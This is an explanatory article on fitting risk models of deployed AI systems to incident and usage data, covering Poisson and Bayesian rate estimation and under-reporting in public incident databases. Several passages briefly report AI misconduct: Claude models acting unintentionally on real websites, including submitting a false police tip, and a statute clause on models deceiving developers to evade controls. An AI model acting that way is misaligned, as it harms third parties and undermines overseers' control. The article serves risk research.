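# Fitting risk models of deployed AI systems to incident and usage records

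## What does it mean to fit a risk model to incident and usage records?

A risk model of a deployed AI system is a formula or simulation that turns quantities such as usage and failure frequency into an expected number or cost of harms. The operator can read some of these quantities off its own logs. Others, such as how often the system will fail in a harmful way, are not known in advance, and these are the model's parameters. Fitting the model means choosing parameter values, or a probability distribution over them, that agree with the records of past incidents and past use. The fitted model can then produce forecasts. Insurers and nuclear engineers have long worked this way, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice as still in its infancy for AI.

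Suppose a company runs an AI assistant. Over the past year, people used it in 40 million sessions, and the company recorded 12 incidents. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. For example, the assistant might have deleted a customer's files, or given dangerous medical advice to someone who ignored it. The company expects 60 million sessions next year and wants to know what it can forecast from these records.

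That depends on what the company wants to forecast. The number of incidents recorded next year is the easiest to forecast, because last year's record is a sample of the same thing. The number that actually happen is harder, because some go unreported. For that, the company also needs the reporting probability, the chance that a true incident enters the record. To forecast losses in money, it also needs the cost of an incident, which can't be estimated from the figures 12 and 40 million. All of these forecasts assume that next year's assistant and users will resemble last year's.

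### From usage to expected loss

The simplest risk model is a product:

expected loss = exposure × incident rate × average severity

Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could occur, here the number of sessions. The incident rate is the expected number of true incidents per unit of exposure, and severity is the harm done by one incident, often in money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for pricing insurance on AI agents. The formula multiplies exposure, incident rate and severity together, then multiplies the result by factors for the system's design, the sector, and the possibility that one fault will hit many customers at once.

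Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk more generally as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. This is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. The probabilities depend on where and how people use the system, so the risk is a property of the deployment and cannot be determined from the AI model alone. For example, an assistant that drafts emails carries a different risk once its owner lets it make payments.

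Expected loss is an average, so it may be the same for a thousand small losses as for one ruinous loss. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for judging changes to AI agents, therefore also allows other summaries, such as the probability of any harm or the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases.

More detailed models break the incident rate into parts. A chain-of-steps model starts from a triggering event and multiplies the probabilities of everything that must follow before harm occurs. A Bayesian network is a graph that links events and gives the probability of each event given the ones it depends on. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses these networks to model AI-assisted crimes such as phishing and ransomware. A Monte Carlo simulation randomly draws a value for every uncertain quantity, computes the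 loss, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range of possible losses.

### Counts, likelihood and posterior

Incidents arrive partly by chance. Even if nothing about the assistant changed, a second run of 40 million sessions would rarely produce exactly 12 incidents again. The standard description of this scatter is the Poisson distribution. Assume for the moment that every incident enters the record, and that incidents occur independently of one another at a constant rate λ per session. The probability of exactly *k* incidents in *E* sessions is then

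P(k) = (λE)^k × e^(−λE) / k!

Here λE is the expected count, e is the constant 2.718..., and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The actual count typically varies from λE by about the square root of λE, so a system that averages 100 incidents a year will often have 90 or 110 with no change in its safety.

Real AI incidents sometimes come close to this pattern. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on press reports. Over a span of 128 months, 57% of the months had no incidents, compared with about 56% expected under a Poisson distribution with the same monthly average. This is a lenient test because it uses only the share of empty months. Independence is also a strong assumption when people are trying to cause the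 harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give the example of phishing, where attackers learn from their first 100 failures before attempt 101.

The Poisson formula goes from a known rate to an unknown count. Fitting goes the other way, because the company knows the count and wants the rate. It uses the same formula but holds the record fixed and varies λ. The result is the likelihood, the probability of the observed records for given parameter values. With λ in incidents per million sessions, the likelihood in the example is

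P(12 | λ) = (40λ)^12 × e^(−40λ) / 12!

If the true rate were half an incident per million sessions, the company should have expected 20 incidents, and the probability of seeing exactly 12 would be about 1.8%. If the rate were one incident per million, it should have expected 40, and the probability of seeing exactly 12 would be about 1 in 7 million. The record is therefore more than 100,000 times as probable under the lower rate, though neither rate is the best estimate. The 1.8% is the probability of the record given the rate, which is easy to confuse with the probability of the rate given the record.

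To get from one to the other, the company has to state how plausible it found each rate before it looked at the record. This distribution is the prior. It might come from an earlier version of the assistant, or from a similar product. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, the distribution over rates after taking the record into account. In the notation of *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to statistical practice, with λ as the parameter and 12 as the data:

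p(λ | 12) ∝ p(λ) × p(12 | λ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; rescaling then makes the probabilities add up to one. The posterior is usually more useful than a single best value because it includes every rate that is still plausible, so the forecast reflects that uncertainty.

The prior matters more when there are fewer records. It matters a lot in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which checks the security organisation OWASP's ranked list of security weaknesses in large language model (LLM) applications against a large collection of incidents. An automatic classifier made many mistakes when sorting the incidents into categories, so the study treats the true rate in each category as a hidden parameter and infers it from the noisy counts. It uses the negative binomial distribution instead of the Poisson because real incident counts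 vary more widely than the Poisson allows. The correction requires the classifier's recall, the share of true cases it catches. For 16 of 20 entries, the analysts had no direct measurement of recall on incidents of AI harm, so they used a prior centred near 1%. At a recall of 1%, there are about a hundred true incidents for each one the classifier labels correctly. The corrected rates for those entries therefore depend at least as much on the prior as on the counts.

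### Two meanings of "calibration"

Modellers often call fitting "calibrating the model", by analogy with adjusting an instrument until its readings agree with a known standard. Forecasters, however, call a forecast well-calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Touzet and colleagues use the word in this second sense when they recommend training experts to calibrate their probability estimates.

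A model can match past data closely and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose the company fits its model carefully and gives a range that should contain next year's incident count with 90% probability. Whether the count falls inside that range is only weak evidence about the 90%. Over a hundred such forecasts, about 90 of the ranges should contain the true count. If only 60 do, the forecaster is overconfident, however closely the model matched past data. If all 100 do, the ranges are too wide, which is also a calibration failure. A company with one product and one forecast a year would need a very long time to test its calibration, so it has to pool forecasts across months, products or types of incident.

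### The order of work

Fitting a risk model starts with deciding what counts as an incident, and this choice can change the estimates more than any later statistical refinement. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions now in use. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires actual harm. There is no agreed rule for whether the same failure, repeated across many users, counts as one incident or many. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, ran into this problem when they searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025 but estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms,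 because a single entry can cover many people.

The modeler next chooses a measure of exposure, which Mengesha and colleagues define as the opportunity for harm to occur. They suggest defining the incident and the exposure together in one question of the form "Among [subjects] that [have the opportunity], how many [risk events] per [period]?" In the example, sessions are a natural unit, but if the assistant can delete files only in sessions where it has access to them, the modeler should count only those sessions. Counting all sessions does no harm while the share with file access stays the same, but it makes the forecast too low if that share grows next year. For autonomous vehicles, Abraham and colleagues could use miles driven, from reports to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, but a good measure doesn't always exist. For deepfakes, they had to use the number of users who had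 bookmarked the leading deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving older bookmarks less weight.

The analyst then writes down the model and fits it. It helps to check the fit before forecasting, for instance by simulating many artificial years from the fitted model and seeing whether the real year would stand out among them. *Bayesian Workflow* treats this checking, and the comparison with simpler and more complicated models, as part of the analysis, because the places where models disagree often show why one of them predicts badly. A backtest is a stricter check, in which the analyst fits the model to earlier records and forecasts later ones that are already known.

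The forecast applies the fitted rate to the expected exposure, which is 60 million sessions in the example. It should include both the remaining uncertainty about the rate and the random variation that would exist even if the rate were known exactly. The last step is to compare the forecast with what happens. Murray and colleagues consider this a main reason for using numbers. If a model predicts ten times the usual damage and the yearly figures don't rise, people can investigate why, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is much harder to prove wrong.

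### Where else parameter values come from

For many AI risks, past records are the poorest source of parameter values. Developers can also use laboratory tests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reviews a method by Jones and colleagues for forecasting rare failures from tests alone. The developer scores each test task by how close the system came to failing, then extrapolates from a small set of scored tasks to the score that only one task in *n* would exceed, where *n* is the much larger number of tasks expected in deployment. For the assistant, the developer would have to estimate the worst score among 60 million sessions from a few thousand scored ones. The method assumes that test tasks and real tasks come from the same distribution. This is a strong assumption because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, deployment can produce failures that earlier testing did not anticipate,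 such as those from new attacks or unplanned uses.

Trout and colleagues nevertheless prefer tests to loss records for pricing insurance today. A test examines the system that is about to run, while an industry-wide loss table averages over systems with very different safeguards. Loss tables also go out of date quickly, because the length of task that an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, by their estimate. Their argument is strong for a product that changes every few months, but weaker for the assistant in the example if the company has changed it little, since 40 million real sessions contain situations that no tester would think of.

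Analysts usually turn to expert judgement when neither records nor tests are adequate. Murray and colleagues rely on it for their models of AI-assisted cyberattacks because data on harm traceable to AI are scarce. They ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each parameter, using a structured procedure meant to limit the group's influence on its members. Experts tend to overrate whatever has recently been in the news, among other known weaknesses, and outsiders can rarely check their estimates. Mengesha and colleagues say the analyst should decline to give an estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

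In practice, analysts combine the sources. Test results or expert estimates can supply the prior, and incident records can supply the likelihood. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks for AI risk partly because they let analysts revise expert assumptions using real observations. Abraham and colleagues propose the reverse order, in which a panel of experts judges the risk after seeing the output of statistical models of incident data. They found these models inadequate for determining risk on their own.

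### How a fit can mislead

More data or computing power does not always fix a poor fit. Non-identifiability means that different parameter values fit the records equally well. For example, the 12 recorded incidents are equally consistent with 12 true incidents that were all recorded and with 120 of which one in ten were recorded. Overfitting means fitting the chance variation in past data. If five of the company's 12 incidents happened to fall in March and it gave March a special rate, the model would match last year better but forecast next year worse. Structural error comes from the form of the model, so no choice of parameter values can remove it. If the company lets the assistant make payments from July onwards, no single constant rate can be right for the whole year.

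## What do the records contain, and what do they miss?

The company in the example could count its own incidents and sessions. Most people who want to estimate the risk of an AI system have neither number. They work from press reports, from filings that a few industries must make by law, or from whatever a developer chooses to publish, and they have to look elsewhere for a measure of use. Each kind of record includes some events and misses others, so the same year can look quite different depending on which one the analyst uses.

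### Databases built from the press

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, and Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, though some run keyword alerts or search in other languages. Editors decide whether each event fits the database's definition of an incident, and they usually file all reports of the same event under one incident number. The resulting collection is fairly clean but small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The yearly figure was below 100 until 2022.

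Because so few people add incidents to the database, their interests affect the count. Atherton (2026) reported in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, up from the 108 Atherton had reported for the three months from November 2025. Part of the increase came from a single research project. After seeing reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched past coverage in the local press and added older cases that had received little attention abroad. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. A model fitted to these counts by country would make Kosovo look like one of the riskiest countries for AI-generated video.

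The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compiles its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* with software instead of volunteers. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the software retrieves AI-related events from Event Registry, a service that groups news articles by event. A language model then labels each event as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident), or unrelated. By mid-September 2026 the monitor held about 17,600 incidents and hazards, roughly eleven times as many entries as the AIID.

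A risk model could not use many of these entries. Those from three days in September 2026 include a warning by China's minister of state security about foreign spies, a UN official's call for regulation, and a television interview with the head of Anthropic. The monitor labels these as hazards, so an analyst can filter them out. But the entries it labels as incidents include Iowa's plan for spending settlement money from Meta, which has the date of the news although the alleged harm to teenagers came earlier. They also include a Ukrainian naval drone's destruction of a Russian one, in which the drone worked as its operators intended.

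Both databases show a steep rise in incidents, but other measures rise less or not at all. OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a conference presentation, found incidents were a stable share of all AI-related news events, and according to the monitor's own page, that share has now fallen. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides the entries into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage while others come and go or decline. Dividing incidents by the amount of AI news corrects for the growth of AI journalism, but it does not show how often AI fails per use, because the number of news stories is a poor measure of the number of users.

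Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders whether their organisations had experienced AI incidents. The share who said yes was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the AIID's yearly count rose by 55%. Among the affected organisations, though, the share reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The AIID's yearly count alone would not show a modeler either survey result.

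### Filings, logs and posts

California's records on self-driving cars come closest to a complete public count. Every company that tests autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads must report each collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. It must also report its autonomous miles every year, and it faces penalties for failing to comply. The records therefore include minor collisions even when no journalist covers them. Abraham and colleagues used 793 of these collision reports.

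A standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires crash reports nationwide for automated vehicles and some driver-assistance systems. Companies do not have to report their miles, so the order provides data on incidents but not on exposure. Abraham and colleagues suggest using the reports for information on severity, which they could not get from the AIID. The severity field available to them was designed to rate the effect on national security, and none of their 75 incidents was rated severe, even though pedestrians and drivers had died in well-known crashes during the period.

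A developer's own logs cover far more use than any outside source, and they contain failures that nobody has complained about. But no one can read billions of conversations, so a failure counts as an incident only after something draws attention to it. Sidhu and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which fast classifiers screen the system's inputs and outputs, slower ones examine whatever the fast ones flag, and periodic reviews search the stored logs for failures that both missed. This arrangement leaves large gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents it studied in generative AI cloud services. Some harms also leave no trace in the log, for example when a user closes the window and acts on bad medical advice.

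Outsiders see only what developers disclose. In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations showed signs of suicidal planning. As of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, Google had released no such figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. To cover the whole market, an analyst has to assume that Gemini's users resemble ChatGPT's.

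Social media posts can fill some of these gaps, and some are submitted to the AIID. People post about failures too small for a newspaper, such as an agent that deletes the wrong files. But the posts come only from users who choose to post, and a screenshot is often the only evidence. A striking failure can also prompt dozens of people to post about similar ones they remember, which makes a sudden cluster of posts hard to interpret.

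### Measures of use

Companies publish usage figures mainly to show growth, so the figures usually cover a company's whole customer base. They rarely match the exposure that a risk model needs.

Even mileage figures can mislead if it's unclear which driving they cover. The California filings that Abraham and colleagues used add up to 23.4 million autonomous miles between December 2020 and November 2024. Waymo alone announced 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. The figures are compatible because Waymo's total includes other states and trips with paying passengers, while the filings come from companies testing in California. But dividing Waymo's nationwide crashes by the California mileage would give a rate several times too high.

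For chatbots, the most common public figure is weekly active users. Mengesha and colleagues needed to know how many people in the United States used any chatbot each week, which no one publishes. They started with ChatGPT, which had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed that about 18% of these users were American, then scaled up using ChatGPT's share of web visits to AI sites, which had fallen from roughly 75% to 60%. That gave about 34 million American weekly chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. For most harms, this total still isn't the population at risk. To study self-harm, for example, they had to estimate how many of these users discuss it with a chatbot.

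The trend in the incident rate can also depend on whether the analyst measures exposure in users or sessions. Suppose a service grows from 100 million weekly users with five sessions each to 120 million with ten sessions each. Exposure grows by 20% in users and by 140% in sessions. If incidents double over the same period, the rate per user rises by two thirds while the rate per session falls by a sixth. Sessions are probably the better unit for a harmful answer, and users for a harm that builds up over months, such as emotional dependence.

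Choosing how to measure usage is harder for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. One instruction may lead to a few actions or thousands, and something could go wrong at each one. An operator can count tasks, actions or hours of running time, but outsiders usually can't count any of these. The three counts will also grow at different rates as agents take on longer tasks.

When no direct measure of exposure exists, analysts look for a proxy, such as the software bookmarks that Abraham and colleagues used for deepfakes. Exposure is hardest to measure for intentional harms. For fraud with cloned voices, Mengesha and colleagues could estimate how many people might receive such a call, but the relevant exposure is how many people criminals actually call. Criminals don't disclose that number, and most failed attempts go unreported. The number of possible victims changes slowly, so dividing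 recorded fraud by it would make almost any increase in recorded fraud look like an increase in risk per person.

### How the counts go wrong

**Under-reporting.** Mengesha and colleagues list six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and make a record that survives. Someone must then report it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If half of the incidents reaching each step got through it, the reporting probability would be (1/2)^6, and the database would contain about 1.6% of all incidents. If press interest raised the pass rate at one step from 50% to 75%, the number of recorded incidents would grow by half with no change in the number that occurred.

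Underreporting is also uneven. A chatbot that produces a shocking answer for an English-speaking user will probably make the news. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Thousands of people may pay more for loans, but none of them has the means to sue and no journalist writes about it. No single correction factor can correct the count, because the probability of reporting differs so much between harms.

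Incidents can enter the records late. In the self-driving data, press reports came out on average 170 days after the incident. The delay curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted has a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for much of the average. An article may then wait months or years before someone adds it to the database. Of the 148 incidents added to the AIID between May and July 2026, at least 37 are dated 2025 and one is dated January 2020. Those 37 equal about a tenth of the AI Index's total for 2025. The AI Index warns that its figures for past years keep changing.

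Developers can also be slow to find and report incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about cases in which its Claude models had acted on real websites in ways no one intended. In July one of them had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. *Fortune* reported that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. A risk model fitted in August to the known cases would have left this one out.

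Reporting delays make the latest months look safer than they were, and forecasters care about those months most. Analysts can correct for this by nowcasting, or scaling up recent counts to account for the fraction of reports that usually arrives late. The correction also magnifies random variation in the counts. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues allowed it to multiply the newest month's count by up to five, so one extra report could add five incidents to the estimate.

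The OECD monitor can list the same event more than once because it groups articles only within a rolling four-day window. If a newspaper returns to a story a week later, the monitor may create a second entry. Duplicates can also appear within the window. On 12 September 2026, the monitor created two hazards from what appears to be the same news, that the heads of leading AI companies wanted to slow development down. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

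A single entry can also cover many cases. One AIID incident from July 2026 covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake. Of the 12 self-harm entries for 2025, which together represented an estimated total of at least 10,014 harms, six described individual people, three described safety tests in which researchers had provoked the chatbot, and three were articles about a wider pattern. Two of those articles accounted for nearly the whole estimate. A Poisson model treats each entry as a separate event, which would be wrong for both the safety tests and the articles.

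The definitions behind the records change over time. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries to match. Until it finishes, a jump in the counts around that date could come from the new method. Definitions also change when someone sorts an existing database into categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify 1,600 AIID incidents by cause and harm. The Initiative has checked samples of the output but has not yet completed a systematic validation, and it asks readers to treat the trends as indicative.

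Titles in the AI Incident Database (AIID) often use words such as "reportedly" and "purportedly", in many cases because nobody has established that AI was involved. One recent entry concerns a fatal crash in Texas in which the driver reportedly said that a Tesla's driver-assistance mode was on. In other cases AI was clearly involved, but it is unclear how much it contributed. ChatGPT logs may show that a murderer asked it questions, without showing whether the answers made any difference. An analyst who counts every allegation will therefore include events that would have happened anyway, but limiting the count to proven cases will miss many true ones.

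### Testing the press record against mandatory filings

These faults would matter less if they stayed constant. A database that always contained 2% of incidents would still show when the number of incidents doubled. Abraham and colleagues checked whether the recorded share stays constant for self-driving cars, where the California filings allow a comparison.

One paper compares monthly counts of the AIID's 75 autonomous vehicle incidents, from July 2014 to February 2025, with monthly counts of collisions reported to the DMV. It gives the overlap as 85 months, but the dates it states, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while the DMV had as many as 22 collisions.

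The two series hardly moved together. Their correlation was 0.123, where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none, so one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Late press reports could have hidden a stronger relation, so the analysts also shifted the series against each other by up to six months in both directions. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a shift of two months, and no shift gave a statistically significant result.

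They then tried a coarser comparison. Their method assigns each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", according to the level of incidents and the recent trend. Applied separately to the two series, it gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Since chance alone would give 9.7%, they computed Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

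Kappa is 0 when two classifications agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Part of the poor result comes from the comparison itself, because the two series could not match in 46 of the 85 months. The AIID had no incidents in those months, which puts them in the phase "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV series never enters that phase, because companies reported at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months the two series agreed 13 times. That is better than one would expect from kappa, but a regulator who relied on the AIID would still have had the wrong phase in two thirds of those months.

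The press record can even move in the wrong direction, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise. In October 2023 one of Cruise's cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, and the company suspended operations. Its collisions in the DMV filings dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, average monthly incidents for the whole industry rose slightly over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to the extra press coverage. The rise was well within chance, but the AIID showed no drop even though one of the two largest fleets had stopped operating.

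The comparison is a limited test of the AIID, because the two series would not match perfectly even if both were complete. The DMV counts every collision in California, including those where another driver hit a stationary robotaxi, while the AIID collects newsworthy harms from anywhere. Its 75 "autonomous vehicle" incidents include a case in which the navigation app Waze directed drivers towards wildfires. Even so, someone fitting a model can't use monthly AIID counts in place of monthly collision counts.

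Abraham and colleagues also calculated a rate per mile. The AIID recorded 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles between December 2020 and November 2024, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, while the raw count stayed flat. They attribute the number of incidents to growing deployment rather than growing danger.

The evidence for this is weak. The fall had a p-value of 0.274, so if the true rate had stayed constant, chance would have produced a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the slope of about −0.065 to +0.019. At the upper end, the rate would have risen by about 0.9 incidents per million miles over the four years, which is more than half its average level. The data are therefore consistent with a large fall, no change or a substantial rise. The rate is also mismatched,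 since it divides incidents from several states by miles from California alone.

Abraham and colleagues had more success when they read the incident reports themselves. They left out Tesla, whose cars had human supervisors, and picked three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, an incident in 2022 that marked Cruise's arrival, and Cruise's departure in 2023. Two of these matched important shifts in the DMV data, which they take as support for the expert panels they propose. But they already knew how the industry had developed when they read the reports. A fairer test would be whether experts can spot a turning point within a few months of it happening.

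### Which laws will produce better records?

California's filings on self-driving cars are useful because they are mandatory, public and paired with the number of miles driven. None of the new laws on AI incidents combines all three features.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents. They have 2 days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, 10 days if someone dies, and 15 days in other cases. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review* (July 2026), so Article 73 will probably yield few reports before then. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report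 incidents to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU authorities have no mandate to combine reports made under the two articles or to share them with the public.

California's SB 53 is in force and applies to a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and the theft of a model's weights if someone is hurt as a result. It also covers a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and clearly increases catastrophic risk. That last clause is unusual because it requires a report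 before any harm occurs. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition. An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

Neither state requires the reports to be made public, and the definitions are so narrow that there may be very few reports. The false police tip would probably not have qualified. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with a reporting duty specific to AI, so most systems in use fall outside all of these laws.

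A new legal duty to report incidents also makes the counts harder to compare over time, even for people who can see the reports. When the law takes effect, companies start reporting incidents they would previously have kept to themselves, so the recorded count jumps even though the systems are no more dangerous. A model fitted to data from before and after that date needs a separate reporting probability for each period.

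## How is an incident rate estimated from counts and usage?

The company in the example recorded 12 incidents in 40 million sessions. Assume for now that every incident entered the record.

The raw rate is 12 / 40 = 0.30 incidents per million sessions, which is also the value of λ that maximizes the likelihood. If the rate stays the same, the company should expect 18 incidents in next year's 60 million sessions. But a single number does not show how far off the estimate could be, and it leaves out anything the company knew beforehand.

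### Updating a prior with the count

Suppose an earlier version of the assistant had about 0.5 incidents per million sessions. The company thinks the new version is probably similar, but it could be much better or worse. A gamma distribution can express this belief. Its density at λ is proportional to

λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

Statisticians call a the shape and b the rate, although b here is a number of sessions, in millions, not an incident rate. The prior's mean is a/b. With a = 2 and b = 4, the mean is 0.5 incidents per million sessions, and 95% of the probability lies between about 0.06 and 1.4, so the prior is vague.

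The likelihood of 12 incidents in 40 million sessions is proportional to λ^12 × e^(−40λ). Multiplying it by the prior gives

λ^1 × e^(−4λ) × λ^12 × e^(−40λ) = λ^13 × e^(−44λ)

The posterior is another gamma distribution, with shape 14 and rate 44. The company adds its incidents to the prior's shape and its sessions, in millions, to the prior's rate, so the prior carries as much weight as 2 incidents in 4 million earlier sessions. The posterior mean is 14/44 = 0.318 incidents per million sessions, and with 95% probability the true rate lies between about 0.17 and 0.51.

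The forecast for *E* = 60 million sessions is 60 × 0.318 = 19.1 incidents. Its variance has two parts:

variance = E × (14/44) + E² × (14/44²) = 19.1 + 26.0 = 45.1

The variance of next year's count is 45.1. Of this, 19.1 is Poisson scatter, which would remain even if the company knew the rate exactly, and 26.0 comes from uncertainty about the rate. The standard deviation is √45.1 = 6.7, and a 95% range for the count runs from 8 to 34. If the company treated 0.318 as the exact rate, it would get a standard deviation of only 4.4 and a range from 11 to 28. This error gets worse as the product grows, because the variance from uncertainty about the rate grows with the square of *E*, while the variance from Poisson scatter grows only in proportion to *E*.

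The posterior mean is also a weighted average of the raw rate and the prior mean:

0.318 = (40/44) × 0.30 + (4/44) × 0.50

Insurers call the weight on the data, E/(E + b), its credibility. Here it is 91%, so the prior has little effect on the estimate. For a new product with one incident in its first million sessions, the credibility would be 20% and the estimate 0.6 per million, below the raw rate of 1.0. The credibility also depends on how sure the company was beforehand. A prior with shape 20 and rate 40 has the same mean of 0.5, but it would reduce the credibility of the data from the 40 million sessions to 50% and raise the estimate to 0.40.

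*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this idea to insurance for self-driving cars, using Waymo's mileage as the exposure. Waymo publishes this mileage as running totals, so the analysis interpolates between them to match the period of the crash reports.

### Regression, clustering and pooling

A single rate will not do if the risk depends on how people use the assistant. Suppose the company has monthly figures and suspects that incidents are more common when the assistant can access files. It can fit a regression:

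log μ_t = log E_t + β₀ + β₁x_t

Here μ_t is the expected number of incidents in month *t*, E_t is the number of sessions, and x_t is the share of sessions with file access. The term log E_t is an offset, which means its coefficient is fixed at one, so doubling the sessions doubles the expected incidents. e^β₁ is a rate ratio. If β₁ is 0.7, sessions with file access have about twice the incident rate of sessions without it.

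Twelve incidents can't support much of this. Suppose six fell in each half of the year, with equal use in both. The best estimate would be that the rate did not change, but the 95% interval for the later rate would run from about a third of the earlier rate to three times it. The offset also assumes that incidents grow in proportion to use, but they might grow faster if a popular product attracts more attackers. With enough data, the company can check this assumption by estimating the coefficient on log E_t and seeing whether it is near one.

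The Poisson distribution also assumes that incidents occur independently, but a single faulty update might cause five in a week. The usual remedy is the negative binomial distribution, which adds a dispersion parameter α:

variance = μ + αμ²

With an expected count of 12 and α = 0.5, the negative binomial has a standard deviation of 9.2, compared with 3.5 for the Poisson. The negative binomial describes a Poisson count whose rate follows a gamma distribution. The company's forecast above is an example, with α = 1/14.

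The amount of clustering can depend on what the analyst counts. Abraham and colleagues took 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database. When they placed each incident in the month it happened, the variance of the monthly counts was only 1.2 times the mean, and the negative binomial fitted hardly better than the Poisson. The overdispersion was much larger when they used the dates of the press reports, as expected, since the 75 incidents produced 565 reports.

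A company with several assistants, or an insurer with many customers, can estimate the prior from the whole group instead of choosing it. The analyst assumes that each system's rate comes from a common gamma distribution, fits a and b to all the counts together, and then estimates the rate of system *i* as

(a + k_i) / (b + E_i)

where k_i is its number of incidents and E_i its exposure. Suppose the group gives a = 2 and b = 4. A customer with 3 incidents in 2 million sessions and another with 30 incidents in 20 million both have a raw rate of 1.5 per million. The pooled estimates are 0.83 for the small customer and 1.33 for the large one, because a high rate in a short record is more likely to be bad luck.

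Pooling works only if the analyst knows of no relevant difference between the systems. If one assistant can make payments and the others can't, pooling will make that assistant look too safe. The analyst can allow for such differences by multiplying the group's rate by an uncertain factor. The Delegation Risk Framework's informal guide, *Incident Database Integration*, gives an example in which a system may be half as risky as similar ones, equally risky or twice as risky. Those factors are guesses, but they at least widen the range of the estimate.

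### Rates that change, and reports that arrive late

Developers fix faults, so last year's rate may be too high for next year. Software engineers have long used reliability growth models, in which the failure rate falls as testing and repair continue. Min, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, applied them to four companies testing self-driving cars in California. They used disengagements, the moments when a car leaves autonomous mode, which companies had to report to the state. Their model for vehicle *i* at time *t* is

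λ_i(t) = λ₀(t) × x_i(t)

where x_i(t) is how much the vehicle drives and λ₀(t) is a rate that all of a company's vehicles share. They compared several shapes for λ₀, including the Gompertz and Weibull curves and a flexible spline. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, they found reliability growth for some of the manufacturers.

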